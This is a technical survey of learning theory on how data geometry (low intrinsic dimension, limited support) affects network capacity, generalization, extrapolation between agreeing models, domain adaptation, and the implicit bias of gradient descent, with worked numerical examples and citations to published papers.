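One way to measure the size of a support Ω is its covering number N(Ω, ε), the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover it. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, 25 balls of radius 0.1 cover a unit square, while a 784-dimensional unit cube needs 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. The Minkowski dimension is the exponent with which the covering number grows as ε shrinks. It need not be a whole number. For the Koch curve, a jagged fractal in the plane, it is about 1.26.

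A covering number can also measure the size of a function class. It is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within ε on the support. A function is β-smooth if, roughly, it has β bounded derivatives. For β-smooth functions on a d-dimensional support, the logarithm of the covering number grows like ε^(−d/β). If the support fills all D dimensions of the input space, D replaces d.

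Complexity bounds for neural networks usually don't depend on the dimension of the support. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) compares several that depend on the size of the inputs, the norms of the weights and the size of the network. It also tightens them by treating networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units as the same network. For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, this divides the volume of parameter space by 100!, which lowers the logarithm of the covering number by about 364. But that logarithm is on the order of 180,000 in a bound of this type, given the network's 78,601 parameters and ε = 0.1.

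The table compares two ways to restrict the inputs. One confines them to a k-dimensional subspace without changing their typical length, and the other divides them all by ten.

| Measure | k-dimensional subspace | Inputs divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension, linear classifiers | falls to k + 1 | unchanged |
| VC dimension, ReLU network with H hidden units | still at least H + 1 | unchanged |
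| Rademacher complexity, linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ B | nearly unchanged | a tenth |
| Log covering number, β-smooth functions | grows like ε^(−k/β), not ε^(−D/β) | falls, most in high dimensions |
| A 2017 covering bound for networks | unchanged | a hundredth |
| A 2019 covering bound for networks | unchanged | falls only through a logarithm |

The VC dimension does not depend on the range of the inputs because the weights can be arbitrarily large. If the inputs shrink by a factor of ten, multiplying the first-layer weights by ten cancels the change. A limit on the weights or on the derivatives prevents this. If the limit B increases in proportion as the inputs shrink, the Rademacher bound does not change.

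### Error rates on manifolds

Covering numbers explain why a low-dimensional support can reduce the number of samples a model needs. Suppose that the true function is β-smooth and that the observations contain noise. Choosing among N candidate functions from n observations gives a squared error of about (ln N)/n, and approximating the true function by the nearest candidate adds about ε². Setting ε² equal to ε^(−d/β)/n gives a total squared error of about

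n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

If the inputs fill all D dimensions of the input space, the exponent contains D instead of d. For β = 2, halving the error takes about 19 times as much data when the exponent contains d = 13, and about 2 × 10⁵⁹ times as much when it contains D = 784.

Three papers from 2019 prove that ReLU networks can reach the faster rate, up to logarithmic factors. *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2019) constructs a network whose early layers compute d coordinates on the manifold and whose later layers compute the function from them. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar construction with a subnetwork that determines which local coordinate system applies to each input.

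In *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Nakada and Imaizumi (2019) don't require the support to be a smooth manifold and instead use its Minkowski dimension d. They cover the support with small cubes and assign each cube a subnetwork that approximates the function there by a polynomial. The number of cubes, and so the size of the network, depends on d. They prove that no method can achieve a better exponent for every β-smooth function and every support of dimension at most d.

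These theorems don't show that a fixed network loses capacity on a manifold. Schmidt-Hieber's bound on the squared error is proportional to

approximation error + (s/n)·(logarithmic factors),

where s is the number of nonzero parameters. The dimension of the manifold does not appear in the second term. The gain comes from the first, because a smaller network is enough to approximate the function on the manifold. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with n = 60,000 and β = 2, the best size is about 4,500 parameters for d = 13 and 57,000 for D = 784. The corresponding squared errors are about 0.08 and 0.95. Since the best s is always smaller than n, the theorems do not cover networks with far more parameters than training examples. They also assume that training finds the best fit in the class, which Schmidt-Hieber calls extremely hard, if not infeasible.

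The constants can be enormous. Nakada and Imaizumi's bound on network size contains a factor of D^d, which is about 4 × 10³⁷ for D = 784 and d = 13. The exponent therefore describes how fast the error falls once the sample is large enough, not the size of the error on a real dataset.

Low dimension can also come from inputs that have no effect on the output. Schmidt-Hieber gives an example in which the support has full Minkowski dimension D, but the network needs only as many parameters as it would without the irrelevant inputs. Nakada and Imaizumi note that nearest-neighbour and kernel methods also adapt to low-dimensional data, though their guarantees cover fewer kinds of support.

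*Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) extends this work to classification. It models each class of images as a low-dimensional subspace. Under this model, the width that a shallow network needs to make the classes linearly separable grows polynomially with the dimension of the subspaces.

### The intrinsic dimension of image datasets

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe how its examples vary. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from the distances between neighbouring images. In a d-dimensional set, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows like r^d, so the ratios between that point's nearest-neighbour distances give an estimate of d.

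| Dataset | Estimate with 3 neighbours | With 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 |

An ImageNet image of the usual size has 150,528 pixel values, so all these estimates are tiny by comparison, but they are uncertain. Other estimators gave between 7 and 96 dimensions for CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues tested their own estimator on images of dogs generated by a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. When they varied ten of these numbers, the estimates were close to 10, but when they varied 128, the estimates from 10,000 images were only 20 to 32. When they added noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, the estimates rose only to between 136 and 197. The method therefore tends to underestimate the dimension when it is high, so the figures for ImageNet may be too low.

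Even if the dimension estimates are correct, they don't explain why networks can learn ImageNet from 1.2 million images. Chen and colleagues' sample-size formula implies that a typical error of ε requires about ε^(−(2β + d)/β) examples. With smoothness β = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10¹⁵ for d = 26 and more than 10²³ for d = 43. For 1.2 million examples to be enough, β would have to be about 6 for d = 26 and 11 for d = 43. The true function must therefore be much smoother than β = 2 or have some other helpful structure.

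Pope and colleagues also tested how intrinsic dimension affects learning. They trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish two breeds of dog in generated images, varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's random numbers. When more of these numbers varied, the networks needed more images to reach the same test error. Resizing the images to between 16 × 16 and 256 × 256 pixels, with the intrinsic dimension fixed, had little or no effect.

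On real images, datasets with a higher estimated dimension mostly needed more training samples, but the order sometimes changed at small sample sizes. Street-view house numbers and CIFAR-10 also needed more similar numbers of samples than their estimated dimensions suggested. Other differences between the tasks probably explain part of this. In the dog experiments, the networks trained until they fitted every training image, so a higher intrinsic dimension did not stop them from fitting the training labels, though it made the labels of new images harder to predict.

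### Linear pieces along the data

The number of linear pieces a ReLU network has on the support measures its flexibility there more directly. In *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, Tiwari and Konidaris (2023) bound the average density of the boundaries between pieces on a manifold for networks with random weights. For the simplest boundaries, the bound is proportional to the number of hidden units, with a constant that depends on the weights and the manifold's shape.

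In one set of experiments, a network with 26 hidden units learned a wave-like function on a circle. The circle crossed roughly 26 pieces throughout training, and the number stayed proportional to the number of units when the circle sat in a higher-dimensional space. On a tractrix, which has a different shape, the number differed, as expected, but was of similar size.

They also trained a network to assign random labels to portraits from art museums, then compared two routes between pairs of generated faces. One route passed through other realistic faces, and the other followed a straight line through pixel space, where most of the images were unrealistic blends. The density of linear pieces was clearly lower along the realistic route. Tiwari and Konidaris conclude that the network could be more expressive with the same number of parameters if more of its pieces lay on the data.

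Patel and Montufar define local complexity as the density of linear pieces over the data, averaged across small random changes in the biases so that a kink just beside an input still counts. They prove that, under their assumptions, this density gives an upper bound on how much the output varies over the data. They describe experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of pieces near the training data dropped late in training, just as the networks became more robust to small adversarial changes in the inputs. The number of pieces on the support can therefore fall even when the support stays the same.

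### Networks can fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) provides the clearest evidence that networks still have a high capacity to fit data when the support is that of natural images. Zhang and colleagues kept the images of standard datasets but replaced the labels with random ones. Image classifiers trained with the usual settings fitted the random labels perfectly. On new CIFAR-10 images their error was 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

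CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 13 to 26. These networks fitted random labels on all 50,000 images, so low dimension alone did not reduce their capacity to a few dozen or a few thousand. For binary classifiers, a combinatorial result makes this argument precise. If a class can produce at least half of all labelings of n inputs, it can label some n/2 of them in every way, so its VC dimension on the support is at least n/2. If it can fit most random labelings, its Rademacher complexity is also close to the maximum, and the resulting bound on the expected loss is useless.

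A network trained on random labels reached almost zero training error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this rules out a popular account of generalization, which holds that training can reach only a simple set of functions, even though the network can represent many more. A simple set would keep training and test errors close together. Random labels force the test error to be high, so the training error would have been high too.

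The experiment also shows that a measure based only on the inputs and the architecture cannot explain why networks generalize when trained on true labels but not on random ones. The support is the same in both cases, so the measure has the same value. To distinguish the two cases, a measure must also depend on the labels or the trained parameters, as the batch functional dimension and the Fisher spectrum do.

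Networks started to fit sooner when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random pixels or Gaussian noise than when they randomized only the labels. A likely reason is that natural images of similar objects lie close together, which makes it harder to give them different labels. A restricted support may therefore slow the fitting of arbitrary labels without preventing it.

### Effective model complexity

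Unlike the VC dimension, Nakkiran and colleagues' effective model complexity depends on the labels and the training procedure. It is the largest number of random samples from a given distribution that a given procedure can fit almost perfectly on average. Suppose the two-weight predictor is fitted by least squares to noisy outcomes. If the inputs lie on the line x1 = x2, it can fit one observation exactly but not two, so its effective model complexity is 1. If they lie in the thin cloud around the line, the complexity is 2. If the outcomes are instead a noiseless linear function of the inputs, the predictor fits any number of observations exactly, and the complexity is infinite on both supports.

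Effective model complexity also depends on training time. In the thin cloud, gradient descent needs thousands of steps to learn the direction across the line, so a briefly trained model usually cannot fit two noisy observations. For image classifiers, the faster start on random pixels suggests that effective model complexity could be lower for natural images than for noise when training time is fixed. But the random-label result shows that, with ordinary training, it can still reach at least 50,000 samples on natural images.

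Nakkiran and colleagues introduced effective model complexity to explain double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. They hypothesize that making a training procedure more complex reduces the test error when its effective model complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, but can increase the error when the two are about equal. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* shows the effect in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels made incorrect. The 2025 paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that the effect has little practical relevance, because it is not expected with early stopping and generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

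High effective model complexity doesn't imply a complicated function on new inputs. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends Curth and colleagues' effective parameter count to neural networks and applies it to CIFAR-10. Among networks large enough to fit their training data, the larger ones did not necessarily use more effective parameters on unseen images, even though they had more capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

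## How far apart can two models be on new inputs if they agree on the data?

Without further assumptions, the two models can differ by any amount. In the two-weight predictor with inputs on the line x1 = x2, w1 − w2 can take any value, and a ReLU network can have a kink of any steepness just beyond the data. Stronger assumptions about the functions reduce the possible difference, sometimes to zero.

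### Functions of limited steepness

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Suppose that f and g are both L-Lipschitz and agree on the support, and let s be the point of the support nearest to a new input x. Since f(s) = g(s),

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| + |g(s) − g(x)| ≤ 2L·‖x − s‖.

If the models agree on the support only to within ε, the bound rises by ε. Without further assumptions, the bound cannot be improved. For example, if f is L times the distance to the support and g is −f, both are L-Lipschitz and zero on the support. They differ at x by exactly 2L·‖x − s‖, where s is the point of the support nearest x.

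When the two models' Lipschitz constants differ, their sum replaces 2L. For example, ReLU(x) has L = 1 and ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 2) has L = 6. The two functions agree up to x = 2. At x = 3, a distance of 1 from that region, the bound is 7 and the actual difference is 5.

L cannot be determined from the data alone, because a network that is nearly flat on the support may be steep elsewhere. For a ReLU network, the product of the norms of the weight matrices is an upper bound on L, but usually a loose one. With four matrices of norm 3, the bound is 81, so two such networks that agree on the data can differ by at most 162 at a distance of 1 from it.

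### Polynomials

Let p be the difference between two polynomials of degree at most n, and suppose that |p| ≤ ε on [−1, 1]. At any x outside the interval,

|p(x)| ≤ ε·|T_n(x)|,

where T_n is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n. For x > 1,

T_n(x) = ½·[(x + √(x² − 1))ⁿ + (x − √(x² − 1))ⁿ].

With n = 10 and x = 1.5, the difference can reach about 7,560·ε. The polynomial ε·T_n attains the bound, and a short argument shows that no other polynomial can exceed it:

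1. On [−1, 1], T_n alternates between 1 and −1, reaching these values at n + 1 points.
2. Suppose that p exceeds the bound at some x₀ outside the interval. Multiply p by a number c between −1 and 1 so that c·p(x₀) = ε·T_n(x₀).
3. On [−1, 1], |c·p| is now smaller than ε. At each of the n + 1 points, ε·T_n − c·p therefore has the same sign as T_n, so it has a zero between each neighbouring pair, n in all.
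4. It also has a zero at x₀. A polynomial of degree n cannot have n + 1 zeros unless it is zero everywhere, which this one is not.

If the inputs fill [−r, r] instead, x/r replaces x in the bound. Two cubics that agree to within ε on [−1, 1] differ by at most ε at x = 1. If they agree to within ε only on [−0.1, 0.1], they can differ by as much as T_3(10)·ε = 3,970·ε at x = 1.

### Analytic functions

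The polynomial bound grows without limit as the degree rises. Analytic functions can contain terms of every degree, but the size of these terms has to shrink. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, consider functions that are analytic and no larger than Q inside the ellipse with parameter ρ that appeared in the Chebyshev bound for sloppy models. From equally spaced samples on [−1, 1], each with an error of at most ε, they construct an estimate whose error at x > 1 is at most about

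(Q/(1 − r))·(ε/Q)^α, where r = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ and α = −ln r/ln ρ,

apart from a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. Two functions of this kind that both match the samples to within ε therefore differ at x by at most twice this amount. The exponent α falls from 1 at the edge of the data to 0 at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, where the ellipse crosses the real line. The theorem gives no control beyond that point, because the function could become infinite there.

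A single Chebyshev term explains the exponent. Taking Q = 1, a term of degree k in an analytic function can have a coefficient of about ρ^(−k). The term is no larger than ρ^(−k) on the data but grows to about r^k/2 at x. If ρ^(−k) = ε, then r^k = ε^α. For example, with ρ = 4.24 and k = 10, the term is at most about 0.0000005 on the data but about 0.004 at x = 1.5.

For this ρ, α is 1/3 at x = 1.5, so two models must agree eight times as closely on the data to halve the possible difference between them there. Demanet and Townsend prove that no method, linear or nonlinear, can achieve a better exponent.

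If the errors can take any values up to ε, more samples help only up to a point, which is about 370 samples when ε/Q is one millionth and ρ = 4.24. Independent random errors partly average out, so more samples keep helping, but slowly. Balancing the two terms in Demanet and Townsend's bound for this case gives an error that falls like N^(−α/2) for N samples, so halving the error at x = 1.5 takes 64 times as many samples.

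The table shows how much two models can differ at x = 1.5 if they agree to within one millionth on the data. The analytic functions are at most 1 in absolute value and are analytic within distance 2 of the data. Their entries omit the slowly varying factors.

| Assumption | Data on [−1, 1] | Data on [−0.1, 0.1] |
|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited | unlimited |
| 1-Lipschitz | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Polynomials of degree 3 | 0.000009 | 0.013 |
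| Polynomials of degree 10 | 0.0076 | 290 million |
| Analytic functions | about 0.01 | about 0.3 |

### Band-limited functions

A band-limited signal contains no frequencies above some limit W. It is analytic everywhere, so its values on any interval, however short, determine it for all time. *A Note on the Capacity of the Band-Limited Gaussian Channel* (1976) describes this as a paradox, since nobody can predict a real signal forever from a fragment. David Slepian resolved it in a 1974 lecture by taking measurement accuracy into account.

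Engineers had long assumed that an interval of length T has room for only about 2WT independent signals. Landau and Pollak examined this assumption in *Prolate Spheroidal Wave Functions, Fourier Analysis and Uncertainty -- III* (1962), using a set of band-limited functions called prolate spheroidal wave functions. As *Information without rolling dice* (2015) explains, these functions are orthogonal and each has a total energy (the integral of its square) of 1 over all time. The functions differ in the share of this energy that lies inside the interval. The shares add up to 2WT. According to *Pseudo prolate spheroidal functions* (2015), the largest shares are very close to 1, and the rest drop quickly to almost 0.

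For 2WT = 2.55, the first six functions have shares 0.996, 0.912, 0.519, 0.110, 0.009 and 0.0004 of their energy inside the interval. The sixth has about 2,600 times as much energy outside the interval as inside. Adding a multiple of it with energy 0.001 inside the interval would barely change the signal there but would add energy 2.6 outside. Later functions have even smaller shares inside, so without a limit on total energy, two band-limited signals that nearly agree on the interval can differ by any amount outside it. Halving the interval halves the number of combinations that measurements can determine.

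*A method with error estimates for band-limited signal extrapolation from inaccurate data* (Xia and Nashed, 1997) therefore treats the problem as ill-posed and proposes a method that includes error estimates. *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (2018) considers a wider class of functions that are analytic everywhere. No ellipse limits how far one can extrapolate these functions, and the distance depends on how accurate the samples are.

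### Uncertainty at a new input

If a model's outputs on the support identify its parameters, two models that agree exactly there also agree everywhere. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions under which this holds for ReLU networks. Approximate agreement guarantees much less, as the cubic shows.

For a model with parameters, the Fisher information matrix gives a local estimate of the uncertainty at a new input. Let F be the total information from all observations, with eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors v_i, and let J(x) be the row of derivatives of the output at x with respect to the parameters. Near the best fit, the covariance of the estimated parameters is about F⁻¹, so the variance of the prediction at x is about

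J(x)·F⁻¹·J(x)ᵀ = Σ (J(x)·v_i)²/λ_i.

Each direction adds to the uncertainty the square of its effect on the new output, divided by λ_i, the information the data provide about that direction. If the data leave a direction free, λ_i = 0, and the uncertainty is infinite unless that direction has no effect on the new output.

When the inputs form the thin cloud around the line x1 = x2, for example, the prediction at (1, −1) is about 100 times as uncertain as the prediction at (1, 1). For the cubic fitted to 10,000 observations with noise of variance 1, the standard error of the prediction at x = 1 is 0.04 if the inputs fill [−1, 1] and 66 if they fill [−0.1, 0.1].

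The formula can miss large differences because it uses only derivatives at one parameter setting. Suppose that all inputs in the data are at most 2 and the model contains a unit a·ReLU(x − b) with a = 0 and b = 5. At x = 3, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero, so the formula assigns this unit no uncertainty. But a = 5 and b = 2 would fit the data equally well and raise the output at x = 3 by 5.

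The formula can also exaggerate the range of predictions. In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) compared it with a sample of parameter settings that fit the data, using the growth-factor model with 48 parameters. For one protein's activity, the formula gave a far wider range than the sample did. Measuring an activity of 3/4 after eight minutes would have contradicted the model based on the sample's range, but not based on the formula's. The formula exaggerates because it ignores higher-order terms in the misfit, which limit the parameters along sloppy directions, where the quadratic part is tiny.

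### Why some sloppy models predict new conditions well

The growth-factor model could predict the outcomes of new interventions because those outcomes depended mainly on parameter combinations that the original data had already determined. Transtrum and colleagues compare such a model to an interpolation scheme, which predicts well between observed conditions even when its parameters are not known precisely. The same model can be useless for new conditions that depend on other combinations.

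The Lennard-Jones potential, a model of the forces between atoms, gives the energy of two atoms at distance r as A/r¹² − B/r⁶, apart from a constant. The first term describes repulsion at short distances and the second describes attraction. In one test in *Bayesian, frequentist, and information geometric approaches to parametric uncertainty quantification* (2021), the data included only distances at which the atoms attract each other. These data determined B but not A, and a model with A = 0, which has no repulsion, was an acceptable simplification. Halving the distance multiplies the effect of a change in A by 4,096 but that of a change in B by only 64, so predictions at short distances depend heavily on A, which the data leave uncertain.

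The same team fitted a more complicated potential for molybdenum disulfide, a material that forms thin sheets, to the forces on atoms near their equilibrium positions. They then used it to predict the energy of a sheet under stretching and compression. When they assumed small errors in the data, the uncertainty in the predicted energy was finite in both cases. When they allowed for larger errors, closer to the model's actual misfit, the uncertainty became infinite under compression but stayed finite under stretching. Many parameter settings that fitted the data implied extremely strong repulsion between atoms at short distances, which has a large effect only when compression brings the atoms closer together.

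One can also use the formula in reverse, to choose training data for a given set of predictions. In *An information-matching approach to optimal experimental design and active learning*, Kurniawan, Neilsen and colleagues (2024) compute G, the information about the parameters required for the predictions to reach a target precision. They then look for a small set of observations with total information F such that F − G has no negative eigenvalues. To leading order, this guarantees the target precision, even if other parameter directions remain completely undetermined. The calculation requires no measured outcomes, because F and G depend only on the model's derivatives and the target precision.

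For molybdenum disulfide, seven of 2,000 candidate arrangements of atoms were enough to predict the energy under strain to within 10%. The method also specifies how precise each measurement must be. This may be why arrangements near equilibrium were enough here but not in the earlier study, which had larger errors. In a simulated ocean, 5% of the candidate receiver positions were enough to locate two sound sources without determining every property of the water and seabed.

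Even well-determined parameters don't help if the model lacks mechanisms that matter under the new conditions, as White and colleagues found for the growth-factor model. A low test error doesn't rule out either problem. *Uncertainty Quantification in Atomistic Simulations of Silicon using Interatomic Potentials* (2024) warns that machine-learned potentials with low training and test errors can still perform poorly on atomic arrangements unlike those already observed.

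### Flat directions in neural networks

For neural networks, dividing by λ_i usually fails because many eigenvalues are zero or nearly zero. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, keep only the flat directions and leave out the division. They use the Hessian of the training loss in place of F and find its m stiffest directions. Their score for a new input is the length of the part of J(x) that is orthogonal to all m:

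score(x) = √( Σ_{i>m} (J(x)·v_i)² ).

To first order, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction when the parameters vary randomly along the flat directions. If m is too small, the score includes directions that the data constrain, and if m is too large, it leaves out some directions that the data don't constrain.

Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks from different random seeds on each of four datasets. The average score of each test input correlated with how much the networks' predictions for it varied, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.87. The flat directions near one solution therefore give some information about how separately trained networks differ.

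In another test, 20 networks learned a noisy sine wave from inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. They disagreed most below −1 and above 2, and less in the gap between 0 and 1, which also contained no data. For one of these networks, with m = 2, an input from outside the training ranges scored higher than one from inside them more than 90% of the time.

### Bounds for a new distribution

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a model on one distribution, S, and using it on another, T. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, measure how different S and T are by the disagreements that a class H of classifiers can produce. For two classifiers h and h′, let D_S(h, h′) be the probability that they disagree on an input from S, and define D_T(h, h′) in the same way. The divergence is

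d(S, T) = 2·max |D_S(h, h′) − D_T(h, h′)|,

where the maximum (strictly, a supremum) is over all pairs in H. It follows that two classifiers that agree on all the training data's support disagree on T with probability at most d/2.

The two-weight predictor shows how weak this guarantee can be. It classifies an input by the sign of w1·x1 + w2·x2. Suppose inputs from S lie on the line x1 = x2 and inputs from T lie on the line x1 = −x2. The weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) then give the same class for every input from S and opposite classes for every nonzero input from T. The divergence is therefore at its maximum of 2, so the bound allows disagreement on every new input.

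The triangle inequality turns the divergence into a bound on the error of any classifier in H:

error on T ≤ error on S + d/2 + e\*,

where e\* is the sum of the errors on S and T of the single classifier for which that sum is smallest. If e\* is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions. But a small e\* means only that a good classifier exists, not that training on S will find it. In the two-weight example with true weights (3, 0), e\* is zero, yet a classifier with weights (0, 3) makes no errors on S and is wrong on all of T.

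Unlike e\*, the divergence can be estimated from inputs without labels, although the estimate adds another term to the bound. For m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, a class of VC dimension V and a failure probability δ, this term is

4·√((2V·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m).

For linear classifiers on images of 784 pixels, V = 785. With 60,000 images from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the term is about 2.2, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The divergence is also a worst case over every pair of classifiers in H, including pairs that training would never produce. *Domain Adaptation* extends this approach to other loss functions.

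### Why reweighting needs overlap

If the correct output for each input is the same under both distributions, one can estimate the loss on T by reweighting the training examples. With densities p_S and p_T,

E_T[loss(x)] = E_S[(p_T(x)/p_S(x))·loss(x)].

This equation requires p_S to be positive wherever p_T is, a condition known as overlap. New inputs outside the support of S never appear in the training data, so no weight can make up for their absence. If a fraction q of the new inputs lies outside the support and the loss is between 0 and 1, the reweighted average leaves out a contribution that could be anywhere between 0 and q.

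Reweighting can therefore adjust the estimate for a narrower range of inputs but not for a wider one. If S is uniform on [−1, 1] and T is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], inputs in the narrow range get a weight of 10 and all others get zero. The estimate is correct on average, although it uses only a tenth of the data. If S and T are swapped, 90% of the new inputs lie outside the support of S, so q = 0.9.

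Overlap can also hold formally but fail in practice. In the thin cloud, the coordinate across the line x1 = x2 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its density is positive everywhere. Suppose its standard deviation rises to 1 in the new distribution. About 96% of the new inputs are then more than 0.05 from zero in this coordinate, compared with about one in 1.7 million training inputs.

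## What decides which of the agreeing models training finds?

When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, the one that training finds depends on the initial weights, the optimizer and any extra penalties in the loss. Linear regression is simple enough to show this exactly.

### Weights that never move

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps against the gradient of the loss. For squared error on N inputs, the gradient is

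(1/N)·Σ (w·x_i − y_i)·x_i,

which is a weighted sum of the inputs. Every step therefore stays within the span of the inputs, and the part of w orthogonal to this span keeps its initial value. Training ends at the smallest weights that minimize the loss, plus this leftover part.

In the two-weight predictor, suppose the inputs are (t, t) with an average t² of 1, the correct output is 3t, and the step size η is 0.1. If training starts at (0.5, −0.3), the gradient is −2.8·(1, 1), so the first step adds 0.28 to both weights, giving (0.78, −0.02). The sum of the weights rises from 0.2 to 0.76, but their difference stays at 0.8. Each step removes a fifth of the error in the sum, and training ends at (1.9, 1.1). The smallest weights that fit are (1.5, 1.5). The remaining (0.4, −0.4) comes from the initial weights, and so does the model's output of 0.8 on the input (1, −1). Starting at (−1, 1) instead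 would make that output −2.

Three changes to the training reduce the leftover part:

- **Smaller initial weights.** Dividing the initial weights by ten divides the leftover part by ten.
- **Weight decay.** With a ridge penalty of (κ/2)·‖w‖², each step multiplies the difference w1 − w2 by 1 − ηκ.
- **Input noise.** Suppose the inputs become (t + σz, t − σz), where z is random with variance 1, while the labels stay the same. With many inputs, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − 2ησ².

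The table shows the results after 1,000 steps.

| Training | Final weights | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (1.90, 1.10) | 0.80 |
| Initial weights divided by ten | (1.54, 1.46) | 0.08 |
| Weight decay, κ = 0.01 | (1.64, 1.35) | 0.29 |
| Input noise, σ = 0.1 | (1.55, 1.45) | 0.11 |

Weight decay and noise would bring the output on (1, −1) to zero with more training steps. That makes the model less sensitive to movement off the line but not necessarily more accurate. If the true weights are (3, 0), the correct output on (1, −1) is 3. Noise pushes the output towards zero because it moves the inputs off the line without changing their labels. Real observations off the line would push the output towards 3.

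The optimizer also affects which model training finds. Suppose the inputs lie on the line x1 = 2·x2, so that the gradient always points along (2, 1), and fitting the data requires 2·w1 + w2 = 3. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at (1.2, 0.6). The Adam optimizer divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so it moves both weights equally and ends at (1, 1). On the input (1, −2), which is off the line, the two models give 0 and −1.

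Real inputs rarely lie exactly in a subspace, but training barely changes the weights along directions in which the inputs hardly vary. In the linear model of Mao and colleagues, for example, 99.9% of the initial error along a direction with eigenvalue 10⁻⁶ remains after 10,000 steps with step size η = 0.1.

### What depth and noise do

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) extends this analysis to networks with several layers. The training inputs lie in a linear subspace, and the paper examines how much a trained network's output varies when an input moves off that subspace.

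They begin with deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L matrices in turn. The product of the matrices is a single weight vector w, with a part w_x along the data and a part w_y orthogonal to it. The data give no information about w_y, but it can still change during training, because the layers share their weights between both parts. For very small steps and suitably balanced initial layers, He and colleagues' equation for w implies that

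‖w_y‖ is proportional to ‖w‖^(1 − 1/L).

With one layer the exponent is zero and w_y stays fixed, as in linear regression. If training makes w ten times as long, w_y grows by a factor of 3.2 with two layers and 7.9 with ten. If training halves the length of w, w_y shrinks to 71% of its initial size with two layers and 54% with ten. He and colleagues prove bounds for both cases, so depth can either reduce or increase the variation off the data. In networks that start with small weights, w_y usually grows.

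Small initial weights still help. Dividing every layer's initial weights by ten makes the final w_y about ten times smaller, whatever the depth, but it also slows training. He and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time that a deep linear network needs to move away from zero, and for four layers this change makes the bound 100 times larger.

Noise orthogonal to the data makes w_y trainable. With noise of standard deviation σ and N training examples, He and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best-fitting w_y is no longer than

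C/(σ√N),

where C depends on the target function and the distribution of the inputs. Weak noise therefore requires many examples, and if there are too few, the best fit can have a larger w_y than the initial weights did. Gradient descent also takes a time proportional to 1/σ² to reach the best fit. Noise that is ten times weaker needs 100 times as many examples for the same bound, and 100 times as long to train.

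He and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a ReLU network never changes the first-layer weights that act on directions orthogonal to the data. Later layers do change and can amplify the effect of these frozen weights, so the bound on the output's variation contains both the frozen weights and the norms of the later layers.

They tested this on 5,000 inputs with three informative coordinates and two that were always zero. After training, they added random values to the two unused coordinates and measured the mean squared change in the output. This change grew with the square of the frozen weights and with the square of the added values, as the theory predicts. Weight decay reduced the change but raised both the training loss and the test loss.

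They also trained networks with noise in the unused coordinates. The mean squared change then fell roughly like 1/(σ²·N^β), with β between 0.33 and 0.46 depending on the network and the number of unused coordinates. For linear networks, β is 1, so halving the squared change takes twice as much data. A ReLU network with β = 0.4 needs about 5.7 times as much. If the noise also affects the informative coordinates, it blurs the function the network is supposed to learn.

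### Small changes that flip the output

Frozen weights can also make a classifier easy to fool. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks of the form

N(x) = Σ u_i·ReLU(w_i·x),

with m hidden units and d input coordinates. The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. The training inputs lie in a subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused. In the theory, training changes only the incoming weights w_i, whose coordinates start as independent normal variables with variance 1/d. The outgoing weights u_i stay fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m.

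When an input in the subspace turns on k units, the gradient of N in the unused directions is the sum, over those units, of u_i times the frozen part of w_i. Each of the gradient's ℓ coordinates has variance k/(md), so its typical length is √(kℓ/(md)). Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If inputs have 784 coordinates and lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, and half the units are on, the typical length is 0.66 and the lower bound is 0.47. The length does not depend on the number of training examples, so more data from the subspace would not shorten it.

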